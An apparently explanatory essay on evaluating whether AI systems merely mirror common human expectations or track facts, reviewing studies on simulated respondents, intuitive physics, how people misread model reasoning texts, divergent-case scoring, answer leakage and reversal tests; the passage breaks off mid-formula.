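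In the first test, participants read 39 statements about two animal communities and chose a teammate from one of them. The larger community had 18 statements about good behaviour and 8 about bad, and the smaller had 9 and 4, so the proportions were equal. The second test was the same, except that participants read news about two companies and chose one to invest in. In the third, participants read two ambiguous stories and rated from 1 to 7 how strongly the events in them were connected, with 4 meaning "uncertain".

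| Test | People | Average of the models | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the community with fewer statements | 46% | 15% | 4% to 32% |
| Chose the company with fewer statements | 40% | 31% | 6% to 66% |
| Rated the connection between events | 4.34 | 5.37 | 4.14 to 6.46 |

The models' choices in the first two tests could have been rational. Someone who starts with no view of either group, and so treats every rate of good behaviour as equally likely, should estimate that rate at 19/28 (67.9%) for the larger group and 10/15 (66.7%) for the smaller, which is a slight reason to choose the larger. But Mai and colleagues also ran a version in which the larger group had the lower proportion of good reports, which made the smaller group the better choice by the same calculation. Four models still chose the larger group significantly more than half the time in seven of eight comparisons.

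For a baseline, the difference between the models' answers and the people's matters more than who was right. A tester who relied on the models would have reported that 15% of people choose the smaller community, when the real figure was 46%. Asking the models to reason step by step narrowed the gap from 31 points to 20.

Several of the nine models are old or small, so the averages may not hold for the best current ones. The newest model in the test, GPT-5.2, was not consistently closer to people than the oldest, GPT-3.5. It was close to people on the investment test (43%), but its average rating for the ambiguous stories was 6.24, while GPT-3.5's was 4.44.

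Models may also already know the result, which is the opposite problem. GPT-5.2, for instance, gave the right direction for nearly all the surprising findings in He's test. A model that has read the day-care study can't easily stand in for someone who hasn't. If the simulated respondents learned from much the same text as the system under audit, the two may agree for reasons unrelated to what people expect.

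Models are still useful for drafting questions and sorting people's written reasons into groups. A tester who also wants to use one for predictions should first compare its answers with those of a human sample on questions about the same subject.

### Near-universal expectations and locally dominant ones

Some of the best evidence on shared expectations comes from research on *intuitive physics*, which is how people understand the physical world without formal training. Kaiser, Jonides and Alexander (1986), in *Intuitive reasoning about abstract and familiar physics problems*, showed 80 University of Michigan students a spiral tube lying flat on a table and asked them to draw the path of a ball after it rolled out. The correct answer is a straight line, because nothing pushes the ball sideways once it has left the tube. Only 31 students drew a straight line, and the usual mistake in this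 task is to draw a path that keeps curving.

The same students drew the path of water through the same tube, and 53 were right. Most people have seen water leave a curved garden hose. Getting the water right first didn't significantly improve their answers about the ball. In a second experiment, some participants justified the difference by saying that water would not pick up a curve from the tube as a ball would. So a baseline that used only the ball would show that most students expect a curved path, and one that used only the water would show the reverse.

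Psychologists disagree about how much such errors reveal. *Grounding Intuitive Physics in Perceptual Experience*, a review, describes the argument that many of them came from abstract and unrealistic tasks. People do well on more realistic ones, such as predicting how a tower of blocks will fall. But in *Tangled Physics*, Croom and Firestone (2024) found that people also make errors about an everyday object. They showed people pairs of knots that looked alike but differed greatly in strength, and asked which would take more force to undo. In four experiments, with photographs, computer images, videos and diagrams, people's judgements didn't match the true order, and their errors were often systematic rather than random. A fifth experiment showed that people could see how the knots differed in structure, so their difficulty was in judging what the difference meant for strength.

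The 50 people recruited for the first knot experiment all lived in the United States. Sailors and scouts have long known which of these knots to trust, so the error is not universal even if most Americans make it. A tester needs to distinguish a *near-universal* expectation, which most people hold in every population sampled, from one that is merely *dominant* in the groups that researchers and AI developers usually recruit. Adding the right audience to a comparison can expose a dominant expectation, but another audience probably won't expose a near-universal one, which the tester will need to check against facts that don't come from people's opinions.

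Research on physics teaching shows how easily people confuse whether a misconception exists in a place with how common it is there. Thijs and van den Berg (1995), in *Cultural Factors in the Origin and Remediation of Alternative Conceptions in Physics*, noted that researchers had reported the same misconceptions in many countries and cultures. Those reports don't show how common the misconceptions are in each place. Abrahams and Sharpe, in *A Comparative Cross-Cultural Study of the Prevalence and Nature of Misconceptions*, interviewed 20 English and 20 Chinese undergraduates at two universities in the north of England. All had stopped studying science at 15 or 16.

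| Topic of the question | English students correct | Chinese students correct |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a moving ball stops if there is no friction | 45% | 95% |
| Whether a heavy object falls faster | 25% | 80% |
| Whether metal and wood left in snow reach the same temperature | 5% | 15% |

The belief that a moving ball must eventually stop was dominant among the English students and almost absent among the Chinese. Most students in both groups got the snow question wrong and gave similar reasons, such as metal feeling colder than wood. Abrahams and Sharpe attributed the differences to teaching. Several Chinese students remembered a lesson about Galileo dropping two balls from the tower of Pisa. An expectation that comes from an experience everyone has, such as touching cold metal, is therefore more likely to be nearly universal than one that a good lesson can remove.

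With 20 people per group, the percentages are rough, and Chinese students who study in England are not typical of China. Nationality also may not be the most useful way to group people. *Exploring Sources of Variation in Studies of Knowledge Structure Coherence* points out that students' explanations of force differ between schools in the United States as well as between countries.

People also tend to explain nature by its purpose, for example by saying that trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe. Psychologists established this mainly with children and students in Western countries and later found it among adults in China. This tendency is a strong candidate for being near-universal, and even some scientists share it, but schooling affects how often people accept such explanations. The evidence is thinner for many other folk beliefs. *A cross-cultural investigation of people's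 intuitive beliefs about the origins of cognition* cites a finding that adults in both the United States and India attribute human knowledge more to nurture than to nature, but two countries are too few to establish what everyone expects, and the paper notes that most earlier research had tested only Western adults.

### How people read an AI system's reasoning

People also share expectations about AI systems. Before they answer, many models write a *reasoning text* that resembles someone thinking aloud. Readers tend to treat it as an account of how the model reached its answer. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which sentences in such a text influenced later ones.

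This question has an objective answer. To find it, the researchers deleted only one sentence from a reasoning text and had the model write the next sentence again. If the new sentence differed in meaning from the original, the deleted sentence had influenced the original. The models always picked the most probable word, so chance couldn't produce the change. Another language model compared the meanings, and the researchers used only clear cases. They checked 200 of its judgements by hand and agreed with all of them.

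The texts came from two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, working on 15 school mathematics problems. Eighty people answered the same 50 multiple-choice questions. Each question showed a target sentence and marked four earlier sentences, only one of which had influenced it. As a hint, the question also showed how the target would have begun without the sentence that influenced it.

In one problem, Carla is downloading a file when her computer restarts, and she has to begin again. The target sentence is a question about whether she loses all her progress. Most participants chose the earlier sentence that describes the restart. The right answer was "First, let me break down the problem into parts." Without that sentence, the model wrote a similar one instead of going straight to the question about lost progress.

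Participants averaged 29% correct, while guessing would give 25%. The best scored 48% and the worst 12%. People with a background in science or engineering averaged 28% and the others 30%. Those with a bachelor's degree averaged 28% and those with a master's 29%. Familiarity with reasoning texts, frequent use of AI and more time spent on a question made no detectable difference either. Most of these groups had 30 to 70 people, so the study could have missed a gap of a few points, but not a large advantage for experts.

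Agreement among participants was not a reliable sign of a correct answer. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer, and that answer was right only 40% of the time. The paper's abstract gives 42%, and the August 2025 revision still contains both figures. Only 40% is possible, because it equals 10 of 25 questions and no whole number of questions gives 42%. Guessing would get 10 or more right about 7% of the time, so it isn't clear that the majority did better than chance.

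Participants' scores also differed widely between the models, from 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's texts to 20.9% on Qwen-3's. The Qwen-3 score is below chance, which suggests that people were following a shared idea of how reasoning works that led them to the wrong sentence, rather than just guessing.

The instructions asked participants which sentence would change the next one if it were missing. Someone needs to know this to explain how the model produced its text. Participants may have understood the logic of the texts well enough. In Carla's problem, the restart really is the reason to ask about lost progress, and the deleted sentence only affected what the model wrote next. But a logical story about the text can convince every reader without explaining how the model produced it.

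The participants all spoke English as their first language and had at least a bachelor's degree, so the study doesn't establish that the misreading is near-universal. Levy and colleagues also tested only two models, on easy mathematics, and asked about one influence at a time. Within those limits, the misreading is a direct example of a shared bias. If an AI system explained Carla's problem by pointing to the restart, readers with and without technical training would probably approve.

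### Wording that raises approval

People may also approve of an explanation because of how it sounds. Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, ran nine experiments with 6,698 people. In one, participants rated circular explanations, which only restate what they should explain. For example, one explanation for why some candy gives off sparks when crushed was that crushing it can produce visible light. Another version added that "charged leptons collide" and that the light takes the form of electromagnetic waves.

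Adding a few words of jargon to circular explanations raised their average satisfaction rating by 0.68 points, from 2.81. In a separate experiment, complete explanations without jargon averaged 4.40, so the increase was about two fifths of the difference between circular and complete explanations. Adding jargon to complete explanations didn't make them more satisfying, and replacing plain words with jargon made them less satisfying.

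Cruz and Lombrozo argue that readers notice the gap in a circular explanation and assume that the technical term fills it. They found that people saw fewer gaps in circular explanations with jargon, even when the words were invented, such as "dryholysis" in place of "hydrolysis". Jargon also made the source seem more expert, whether the explanation was circular or complete. But it didn't make complete explanations more satisfying, so respect for expertise can't be the whole reason it made circular ones more satisfying.

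Fluent writing can have a similar effect, even though it makes a text easier to read and jargon usually makes it harder. The earlier rating data suggest that people reward typical text for being typical. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who evaluated AI answers relied more on surface features as the tasks grew denser. This evidence is weaker because the researchers changed both the tasks and the scoring method between rounds.

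These effects can't bias baseline predictions that people make before reading any explanation, but they can bias ratings of the explanation itself. A tester who wants such ratings can give half the raters a plain version and the other half a version with the same content but added jargon, so that any difference in approval comes from the wording.

Asking raters to explain the phenomenon themselves can also help. When Cruz and Lombrozo's participants did this after reading a circular explanation with jargon, their ratings of it fell by 0.42 points, while ratings of circular explanations without jargon rose slightly. In a baseline survey, participants write their reasons before they read anything, and these experiments don't show whether the exercise works as well in that order.

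## Testing predictions where expectation and fact differ

Mirroring and tracking give different answers only in a *divergent case*, where the established fact differs from what most people expect. A system that mirrors will get such a case wrong, while one that tracks may get it right. To use these cases, a tester needs the system to make a definite prediction before the result is known. The tester also needs to score these predictions separately from those about ordinary cases, where the expectation is right.

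### Turning an explanation into a prediction

Many explanations are loose enough to fit almost any result. Suppose a clinic plans to text patients the day before an appointment, and an AI system explains that this will help because people forget. If missed appointments then fall by 1%, or fall only among the young, the explanation still seems to fit. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Credit*, dealt with this problem by using a card with six fields. For the clinic, a completed card might look like this:

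| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Direction | Missed appointments will fall |
| Size | By 10% to 25% over three months |
| Something to observe along the way | More patients will cancel in advance |
| Where the effect should be largest | Appointments booked more than a month ahead |
| What would count against the explanation | No fall among patients who read the text |
| What would happen under a different condition | Texts sent a month early will make little difference |

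Language models rarely provide all this unless asked. In one experiment by Ning and colleagues, none of 60 ordinary research proposals covered all six fields, but 59 of 60 did when the prompt asked for them.

The tester then stores the card with the date, the model version and the exact question, before anyone who could change it learns the result. The baseline survey has to be finished by then too. The tester should decide in advance how many attempts the system gets and which one counts, since ten attempts will usually include one that looks good afterwards.

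A correct prediction doesn't show that the explanation contributed to it. To measure the contribution, Ning and colleagues had a language model forecast the results of 336 planned machine-learning experiments. The model made some forecasts from a description of the experiment alone, some with the experiment's explanation added, and some with an explanation borrowed from another experiment. An explanation that contains useful information about its own experiment should reduce the error more than a borrowed one does, but the study did not confirm such a benefit.

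The method can detect a useful explanation. In a separate check on 40 tasks, the researchers wrote the explanations themselves and gave the forecaster either a true or a false account of the pattern in the data. Its average error was 3.8 percentage points with the true account, 6.4 with no account and 8.2 with the false one.

Explanations can also make forecasts more consistent without making them more accurate. In the experiments on predicting chemical toxicity, adding the explanation brought repeated forecasts 64.5% closer together, and adding a borrowed one brought them 59.1% closer. The average error hardly changed in either case, so a tester who took consistency as a sign of knowledge would have been misled.

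In another set of experiments, 58.6% of the explicit predictions of direction were right. However, 109 of the 111 predictions were that the change would improve the result, and predicting improvement every time would have scored 57.7%. An overall score can therefore mostly reflect how often the most common prediction is right.

### Scoring divergent cases separately

Suppose the common expectation is right in 900 of 1,000 cases with yes-or-no outcomes. A pure mirror always gives the expected answer. Compare it with a source that is right 85% of the time in every kind of case, a contrarian that always contradicts the expectation, and a coin:

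| Source | 900 ordinary cases | 100 divergent cases | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure mirror | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Right 85% of the time everywhere | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Contrarian | 0% | 100% | 10% |
| Coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If $c$ is the share of ordinary cases, overall accuracy is

$$A = c\,A_{\text{ord}} + (1-c)\,A_{\text{div}}$$

where $A_{\text{ord}}$ and $A_{\text{div}}$ are the accuracies on the ordinary and divergent cases. The mirror's overall score is simply $c$, so it beats any source whose accuracy is below $c$. A developer who chose between the first two sources by their overall scores would choose the mirror.

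Divergent cases alone aren't enough either, because the contrarian gets all of them right. The tester can add a source's accuracy on ordinary cases to its accuracy on divergent ones. Suppose a source gives the expected answer with probability $q$, whatever the facts are. It will be right with probability $q$ on ordinary cases and $1-q$ on divergent ones, so its two accuracies add up to 1, as they do for the mirror, the contrarian and the coin. The source that is right 85% of the time has a sum of 1.7. A sum well above 1 is evidence that the answers contain information about the facts beyond what the expectation provides.

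There is an exception when the expectation is stronger in some cases than in others. A system that copies the spread of opinion gives an answer 95% of the time if 95% of people hold it. If the ordinary cases all have 95% majorities and the divergent ones all have 60% majorities, the system will be right 95% of the time on the first and 40% on the second. The sum is 1.35, even though the system has no information about the facts. To avoid this, the tester should compare ordinary and divergent cases in which similar shares of people held the expected view.

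A pure mirror gets every divergent case wrong, so a handful of cases is enough to expose it. It takes more to distinguish a good source from one that guesses, or that mirrors half the time. To tell 80% accuracy from 50%, the number of divergent cases needed is roughly

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2}}{0.8 - 0.5}\right)^2 \approx 19$$

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a source that is 80% accurate. The tester could use 20 divergent cases and require at least 15 correct answers. A guesser would pass about 2% of the time, and a source with 80% accuracy would pass about 80% of the time. Distinguishing 80% accuracy from 70% takes about 150 cases.

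If only one case in ten is divergent, a random sample needs about 200 cases to include 20 divergent ones. Repeating the same question doesn't reduce this number, because a system that is wrong about a case will usually be wrong about it again.

### Forty policy findings

The test of policy findings by He is the closest published example of divergent-case scoring for language models. It classifies 40 findings from economics and social science as obvious (13), ambiguous (6) or counter-intuitive (21). The counter-intuitive findings include the day-care fine, a fall in violent crime when violent films are released, and a rise in violent crime caused by laws that allow people to carry concealed handguns. Four models answered each question ten times under each of five prompts, for a total of 8,000 trials.

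Overall accuracy was 79.6%, but the questions came in two formats that need to be considered separately. Fourteen "one-sided" questions stated a hypothesis and asked for yes or no, and the models got 98.7% of these right. However, the correct answer to all 14 was "no", so a program that always answered "no" would have scored 100%. Thirteen of the 21 counter-intuitive findings were in this format, so only eight are much use for testing the models.

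The other 26 questions were "two-sided", meaning the models had to choose between an increase, a decrease and no significant change. Accuracy on these questions was 69.3% and differed greatly between models.

| Model | All 26 two-sided findings | The 8 counter-intuitive ones |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 94.3% | 94.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.6% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% | 64.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 51.7% | 43.2% |

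He's main result is that asking a model to reason step by step raised accuracy by 26.7 percentage points on the obvious two-sided findings but by 13.8 points on the counter-intuitive ones. The odds of a right answer rose by a factor of about 17 on obvious findings and about 5 on counter-intuitive ones. He concludes that the models have the relevant knowledge but often fail to use it when it conflicts with intuition.

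Most errors were stable, so taking the majority of ten answers barely helped. Voting between different models may not help much either. The Decoder described a science benchmark on which the models often gave the same wrong answers to the hardest questions.

These results don't fit simple mirroring. A pure mirror would score close to 100% on obvious findings and 0% on counter-intuitive ones, but the models averaged 68.2% and 69% on the two-sided versions. The averages also hide differences between the prompts. He's published percentages allow us to calculate accuracy on the other 18 two-sided findings, 13 of which are obvious and 5 ambiguous:

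| Prompt | 8 counter-intuitive findings | Other 18 findings |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 70% | 73% |
| "You are an experienced econometrician" | 65% | 48% |
| Reason step by step | 84% | 97% |
| Fill in a detailed reasoning template | 85% | 98% |
| Some analysts argue there was no effect | 42% | 31% |

With the plain question, the models did almost equally well on intuitive and counter-intuitive findings. With the econometrician prompt and the one that suggested no effect, they did better on the counter-intuitive findings. They did worse on them, as mirroring predicts, only with the two reasoning prompts, and even then they got most of them right.

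The wording of the questions may explain part of this pattern. The prompts asked what would have happened if the policy had *not* been implemented. In the day-care case, the fine increased lateness, so the right answer is "decrease". A model that knew the result but answered as if the question were about the fine's effect would have said "increase" and been marked wrong. This mistake is as easy to make on an obvious finding as on a surprising one, which would explain why models missed so many obvious findings when asked plainly. Step-by-step reasoning could have prevented most of these mistakes and left the errors that come from intuition, which would produce the gap in the table. This remains a guess because he did not run a version that asked directly about the policy's effect.

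The gap also depends on very few cases. The models did worst on the handgun laws (38%) and the day-care fine (39%), and without these two the counter-intuitive findings would average about 79%. There were 1,600 trials on the eight findings, but differences between findings accounted for two thirds of the variation not explained by model, prompt and category. By a standard approximation, those 1,600 trials give about as much information as 12 independent ones.

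It's also unclear whether the "counter-intuitive" findings go against a shared expectation, because he classified them alone. Three annotators, with backgrounds in economics, statistics and medicine, then predicted all 40 results without seeing the answers. Their agreement was only 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, a level usually called "fair". Each got 25 or 26 right. Since only 19 findings were not counter-intuitive, each annotator must have correctly predicted at least six of the 21 counter-intuitive ones. Properly measuring what people expected before classifying the findings might have put several in a different group.

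Finally, He deliberately chose studies prominent enough to be in the models' training data. GPT-5.2's 94.5% accuracy could therefore come from memory and might not carry over to surprising, unpublished results. A study's citation count made no detectable difference to accuracy, but citations are a crude measure of how often a result appears in training text.

### Results the models could not have read

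Other researchers have tested models on results published after their training data ended. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) has 405 questions drawn from physics, biology and chemistry papers that appeared after March 2025. Each question describes an experiment and asks for its outcome, as a multiple choice, a number or a short written answer. The models had no web access. Fifteen models scored between 14% and 26%, and human experts scored about 20% on questions in their own fields. Gemini 3 Pro is first on Scale AI's *SciPredict* leaderboard, with 25.3%. The leaderboard doesn't include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, which may do better.

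The experts also rated how predictable each outcome was without running the experiment. Their accuracy was about 5% on the outcomes they rated least predictable and about 80% on those they rated most predictable. The models' own ratings were almost unrelated to their accuracy, but the models did better on the questions that the experts rated as predictable. Mirroring could produce this pattern, but so could tracking, since outcomes that follow from well-known principles are easier for everyone to predict.

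The most useful questions for detecting shared bias would be the remaining fifth of the "predictable" questions, which experts expected to answer correctly but got wrong. If several experts had made the same mistake on a question, that question would be a divergent case for their group. Sehwag and colleagues do not report how the models did on this fifth.

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) tested current models in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* Three models proposed 288 changes to programs for eight prediction tasks, such as estimating taxi fares. Each model implemented its own changes, and the researchers measured the new scores. Five models predicted these scores from the program and the proposed change. The researchers excluded 19 changes because the run failed or a model gave no usable prediction, which left 269.

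| Model | Right direction | Variation explained ($R^2$) | Predicted change per unit of real change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78% | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| GLM-5.3 | 72% | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 0.13 | 0.21 |

$R^2$ is 1 when predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the results, and 0 when they are unrelated to them. All five models underestimated large changes. The study has no human scores.

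Bansal and colleagues tried to balance the outcomes by asking for half of the ideas to improve the score and half to worsen it, so that always predicting improvement would no longer be accurate. The bad ideas had to be ones that a competent researcher might propose in good faith. Ideas meant to improve the score did so 88%, 62% or 52% of the time, depending on which model wrote them. Ideas meant to worsen it improved it 15%, 15% and 27% of the time. Someone who assumed that every idea would do what its author intended would therefore still be right roughly 74% of the time, counting unchanged scores as correct for the bad ideas. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 did no better than that, and GPT-6 Astra did only slightly better. The models weren't told the intention, so they can't have followed this rule directly, but their predictions may reflect the same assumptions as the author's about what usually works.

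About a quarter of the ideas, or roughly 70, didn't have the intended effect. These are the closest the study comes to divergent cases, and they are more than enough for the calculation above. Bansal and colleagues give two examples of ideas that were meant to worsen the score but improved it. One was to simplify a dog-breed classifier by penalizing large weights ten times as heavily. Opus 5.5 predicted the wrong direction for both. Two examples don't establish a rate, but anyone can calculate one from the data the researchers released. We would still need to survey machine-learning engineers to find out whether people had the same expectations as the models that wrote the ideas.

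*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) tested whether models could forecast trial results from the plans researchers had registered beforehand. GPT-6 Astra answered 862 questions about 21 papers released since May 2026. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations of the outcome, compared with 0.082 for a rule that predicted the average effect in the other papers. This is good evidence that the model can forecast the size of effects in new studies. But relatively few of the effects were negative, and a few papers accounted for much of the squared error. Vivalt did not compare the forecasts with what people expected for each trial, so we can't tell whether the worst forecasts were for results that also surprised people.

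An older benchmark, BrainBench, made the idea of testing models on unpublished results well known. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) showed models and 171 neuroscientists two versions of a paper's abstract, one with altered results. The models picked the real one 81.4% of the time and the neuroscientists 63.4%. Those models are now obsolete, but the study is still evidence that models don't simply copy experts' expectations. If they did, they should have found the same items difficult, but the correlation between an item's difficulty for a model and for the experts was only 0.15, compared with 0.75 between one model and another. In *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (Luo, Ramscar and Love, 2024), small models trained on neuroscience papers with every character in reverse order did about as well as models trained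 on normal text, and agreed even less with the experts about which items were hard. So models can learn regularities in research results that experts haven't. The high correlation between models also means they can share errors that people don't make, which a baseline of human expectations won't predict.

None of these four tests scored its results separately by how much they surprised people. Surveying people about hundreds of experiments is expensive, and language models may provide a cheaper way to grade surprise. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025) used five language models to measure how improbable more than 2 million papers were. The models assigned lower probabilities to papers that a panel of 11 scientists had called surprising than to papers the panel had called unsurprising. A tester could use this measure to find candidates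 for a human survey. Replacing the survey with it would be circular, because the tester would be selecting cases that language models rate as improbable and then finding that language models get them wrong.

### Leaked answers

A system that has already seen the result can get a divergent case right without being able to predict anything. If it has memorized 80% of the surprising results in a test and repeats the audience's expectation on the rest, it will score 80% on divergent cases, the same as a source that is good at predicting. Leaks are probably worse for divergent cases than for ordinary ones, because surprising results attract more news coverage, blog posts and textbook examples.

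The usual protection against leaks is to use only results published after the model's training data end. But researchers often present findings at conferences or post summaries long before publication, so Vivalt searched for such early disclosures and excluded any paper with a result that had appeared too soon. The models also had to report any results they remembered. They reported none from the remaining papers but some from the excluded ones, so the question can catch leaks. Vivalt also removed up to half of the papers, starting with the ones a model had forecast best, and the models still beat the average of the other papers. If leaks had produced the good scores, removing those papers should have eliminated the advantage.

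A fixed set of questions also goes out of date as newer models arrive. SciPredict's questions come from papers published after March 2025. According to Vivalt, the training data for Claude Opus 4.6 run to August 2025, so they may include some of those papers.

People can know the answers too. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) compared people with GPT-4o, an old model, on forecasts of advances in AI research that had mostly already happened. The people scored 73.0% on yes-or-no questions, against the model's 52.5%, and were told to skip any advance they recognised. This precaution matters for a different reason in a baseline survey, where people who already know a surprising result will make it look expected, and the tester may then discard a good divergent case.

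### Surprising findings that turn out to be wrong

When a study contradicts a common expectation, the study is sometimes wrong. Even a small error rate in published research can account for a large share of the cases that appear divergent. In the earlier example of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, the expectation is right in 900. If published results are wrong in 5% of cases of both kinds, 45 of the 900 ordinary cases will look divergent, and 95 of the 100 truly divergent cases will be recorded correctly. The tester will therefore see 140 divergent cases, and in 45 of them, or 32%, the expectation was right.

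A source that always knew the truth would score only 68% on these 140 cases, and the tester might conclude that it mirrors a third of the time. The same source would score over 99% on the cases that look ordinary. The published results have the same error rate for both groups, but nearly all of the effect is on the divergent score.

He acknowledges that researchers still dispute some of the findings in the policy test, including the one on handgun laws, which the models got wrong most often. A model that answers against a disputed finding may be mirroring the common view or giving reasonable weight to the studies on the other side. Testers can reduce the problem by using results other teams have replicated and by reporting the score with and without the disputed cases. But replication takes years, and by then the result is likely to be in the training data. A large trial with a registered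 plan is a reasonable compromise, because its result is more reliable than a small study's and testers can use it the day it comes out.

### Choosing cases because they are surprising

Collecting famous surprises is the quickest way to get 20 divergent cases, but the collection can't show how often the system is wrong in ordinary use, where most expectations may be right. It will also contain more false findings than a random sample of results, for the reason just given. A system may also learn that questions of this type usually have a surprising answer. For example, someone who asks what happened when a day-care centre introduced a fine is probably asking because the result was surprising. A system that learns this will behave like the contrarian in the table and get full marks on a test made up only of surprises.

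Mixing in ordinary cases with the same format and subject matter exposes a contrarian model, because it will get those cases wrong. The mix must not give away the answer in some other way. In He's test, the answer to every one-sided question was "no", and the answer to a two-sided question was never "no significant change". A model that tended to predict no effect would have done very well on the one-sided questions and very badly on the two-sided ones, regardless of how well it could predict the policies' effects.

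The tester should avoid choosing cases by looking at the system's mistakes. If someone asks a system 500 questions, keeps the 20 it got wrong and then finds a common belief to explain each error, the system will appear to mirror those beliefs even if its errors were random.

A better procedure is to choose cases by a rule that doesn't depend on their results, such as every trial in a registry that will report in the next six months. The tester surveys people about all of them and collects the system's predictions before the results arrive. The divergent cases are those where the result differs from what most people surveyed expected. This takes longer and needs perhaps 200 trials, but it also gives an unbiased estimate of how often the common expectation is wrong.

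Well-documented trials may still be unrepresentative. Vivalt warns that they may be the easiest to forecast, and found that forecasts tended to be better for trials with longer descriptions. If people rely most on intuition when trials have short descriptions, a test based on a registry will underestimate the problem.

### Right for the wrong reason

A correct prediction on a divergent case is evidence against mirroring, but the explanation behind it can still be false. Suppose most people expect the clinic's texts to reduce missed appointments, and an AI system predicts an increase because patients will find the texts annoying. Missed appointments do increase, but only because the texts gave the wrong time, so the test credits the system for a false explanation.

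A false explanation will often predict the right direction by luck, because there are only two. The other fields on the card make this less likely. If annoyance is the cause, patients who received more texts should miss more appointments, and patients whose text gave the right time should miss more than those who received no text. Each further prediction is another chance to detect a false explanation, provided the system made the prediction before the result came in.

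## Changing the facts while the audience stays the same

Unlike the invariance test, a *reversal test* changes the facts and keeps the audience fixed. It replaces a finding with its opposite and checks whether the explanation changes, or whether people become less willing to accept it.

In the earlier example, late pick-ups rose by 6 a week. A system that reads the attendance records with a shared error of −10 puts the change at −4, and so does a mirror that repeats a common expectation. If both systems are then given altered records in which late pick-ups fell by 6, the first system's answer drops to −16, while the mirror's stays at −4. The first system's two answers differ by 12, which is the true difference between the two sets of records, because the error cancels. So a reversal test can show whether a system responds to the facts, but not how far off its answers are.

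### Nozick's sensitivity condition

Philosophers use a similar test to decide whether a belief counts as knowledge. Someone who looks at a stopped clock when it happens to be right has a true belief about the time, but would have held the same belief an hour later, when it would have been false. Robert Nozick (1981) ruled out such cases with the *sensitivity condition*, under which a person knows something only if they would not believe it if it were false. Tracking is the same condition applied to explanations. An AI system fails it if the system tells everyone that lateness fell because parents avoid costs, and would have written the same thing whatever the records showed.

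A standard objection comes from Nozick's own book. A grandmother sees that her visiting grandson is well. If he were ill, other people would tell her he was well to spare her feelings, so she would believe it anyway. She fails the condition, yet she seems to know that he is well, because she can see him. Nozick replied by tying the condition to the method she used, so that it concerns what she would believe if her grandson were ill and she were looking at him.

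Zhao (2025), in *On Mentioning Belief-Formation Methods in Sensitivity Subjunctives*, shows why the wording of that reply matters, using the example of a grandmother whose eyesight is too poor to tell a sick person from a healthy one. If her grandson were ill, she would again rely on what others told her rather than on her eyesight. She therefore passes if the condition is only that her eyesight would not have produced the false belief. If the condition also keeps her looking at him, she fails, which is the right verdict because she doesn't know that he is healthy. A tester should therefore keep the method constant across both versions, including the model, instructions and tools. If a system answers from the attendance records in one version and from a web search in the other, the comparison doesn't show how it uses the records.

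Keeping the method fixed creates a different problem. In another of Zhao's cases, Ernie drops a rubbish bag down a well-maintained chute that has never failed, and believes the bag is now in the basement. He would believe this even if the bag had snagged on the way down, but most people would say he knows where it is. According to *Sensitivity Principle in Epistemology*, the usual response to such problems has been to replace sensitivity with safety, which roughly requires that the belief could not easily have been false.

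Ernie's case shows why a tester who changes the facts must give the system the altered result or evidence of it. Suppose a system has good evidence that text reminders reduce missed appointments. If it isn't told that one clinic's messages never arrive, it will predict the same reduction there, and that prediction alone doesn't show that it is mirroring.

### Lazarsfeld's soldiers

In 1949 the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld reviewed *The American Soldier*, a study of more than half a million American soldiers in the Second World War. He began with a list of findings that seemed too obvious to need research. Grogan-Kaylor, in *Everything Is Obvious Once You Know The Answer*, quotes three of them:

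- Better-educated men showed more psychoneurotic symptoms than less-educated men.
- Men from the country were usually in better spirits than men from cities.
- Southerners coped better than Northerners with the heat of the South Sea Islands.

Each of these is easy to explain. Scientific American's *The Anti-Predictor*, for example, explains the first by saying that country men were used to hard labour and harsh living conditions. Lazarsfeld then said that every statement was the opposite of what the researchers had found. City men had adjusted better, and less-educated men had shown more symptoms. The third statement wasn't quite the opposite of the finding, because the researchers found no difference between how well Southerners and Northerners had coped.

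Writers often have opposite explanations ready for opposite results. *Everything is Obvious (once you know the answer)* (2011), Good Authority's review of Duncan Watts's book on the subject, describes two kinds of story in popular economics. In one, people respond rationally to incentives, and in the other they are irrational and need an economist to correct them. A writer could use the first if a day-care fine worked and the second if it backfired.

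Training in the subject may not help much. The Society for the Teaching of Psychology describes a classroom exercise in which students guess the results of studies. Psychologists with doctorates guessed no better than the students, and the teacher who runs the exercise finds it easy to make up a convincing story for either result.

Lazarsfeld's list was a rhetorical device, however. He didn't count how many readers believed it, or show anyone the true findings for comparison. Both are necessary to measure how strongly a reader's acceptance of a finding indicates that it is true.

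### Testing readers

A tester can turn Lazarsfeld's list into an experiment:

1. Choose findings that few people have heard of, and write a reversed version of each.
2. Have the same AI system explain both versions at the same length.
3. Assign readers to the true or the reversed version at random, so that the two groups are alike.
4. Ask each reader whether they accept the finding and its explanation.
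5. Compare the rates of acceptance, and then tell readers which findings were false.

The comparison gives a *likelihood ratio*, which is the number by which an observation multiplies the odds that a claim is true. If $C$ means that an explanation convinces a reader and $T$ means that the finding it explains is true, the ratio is

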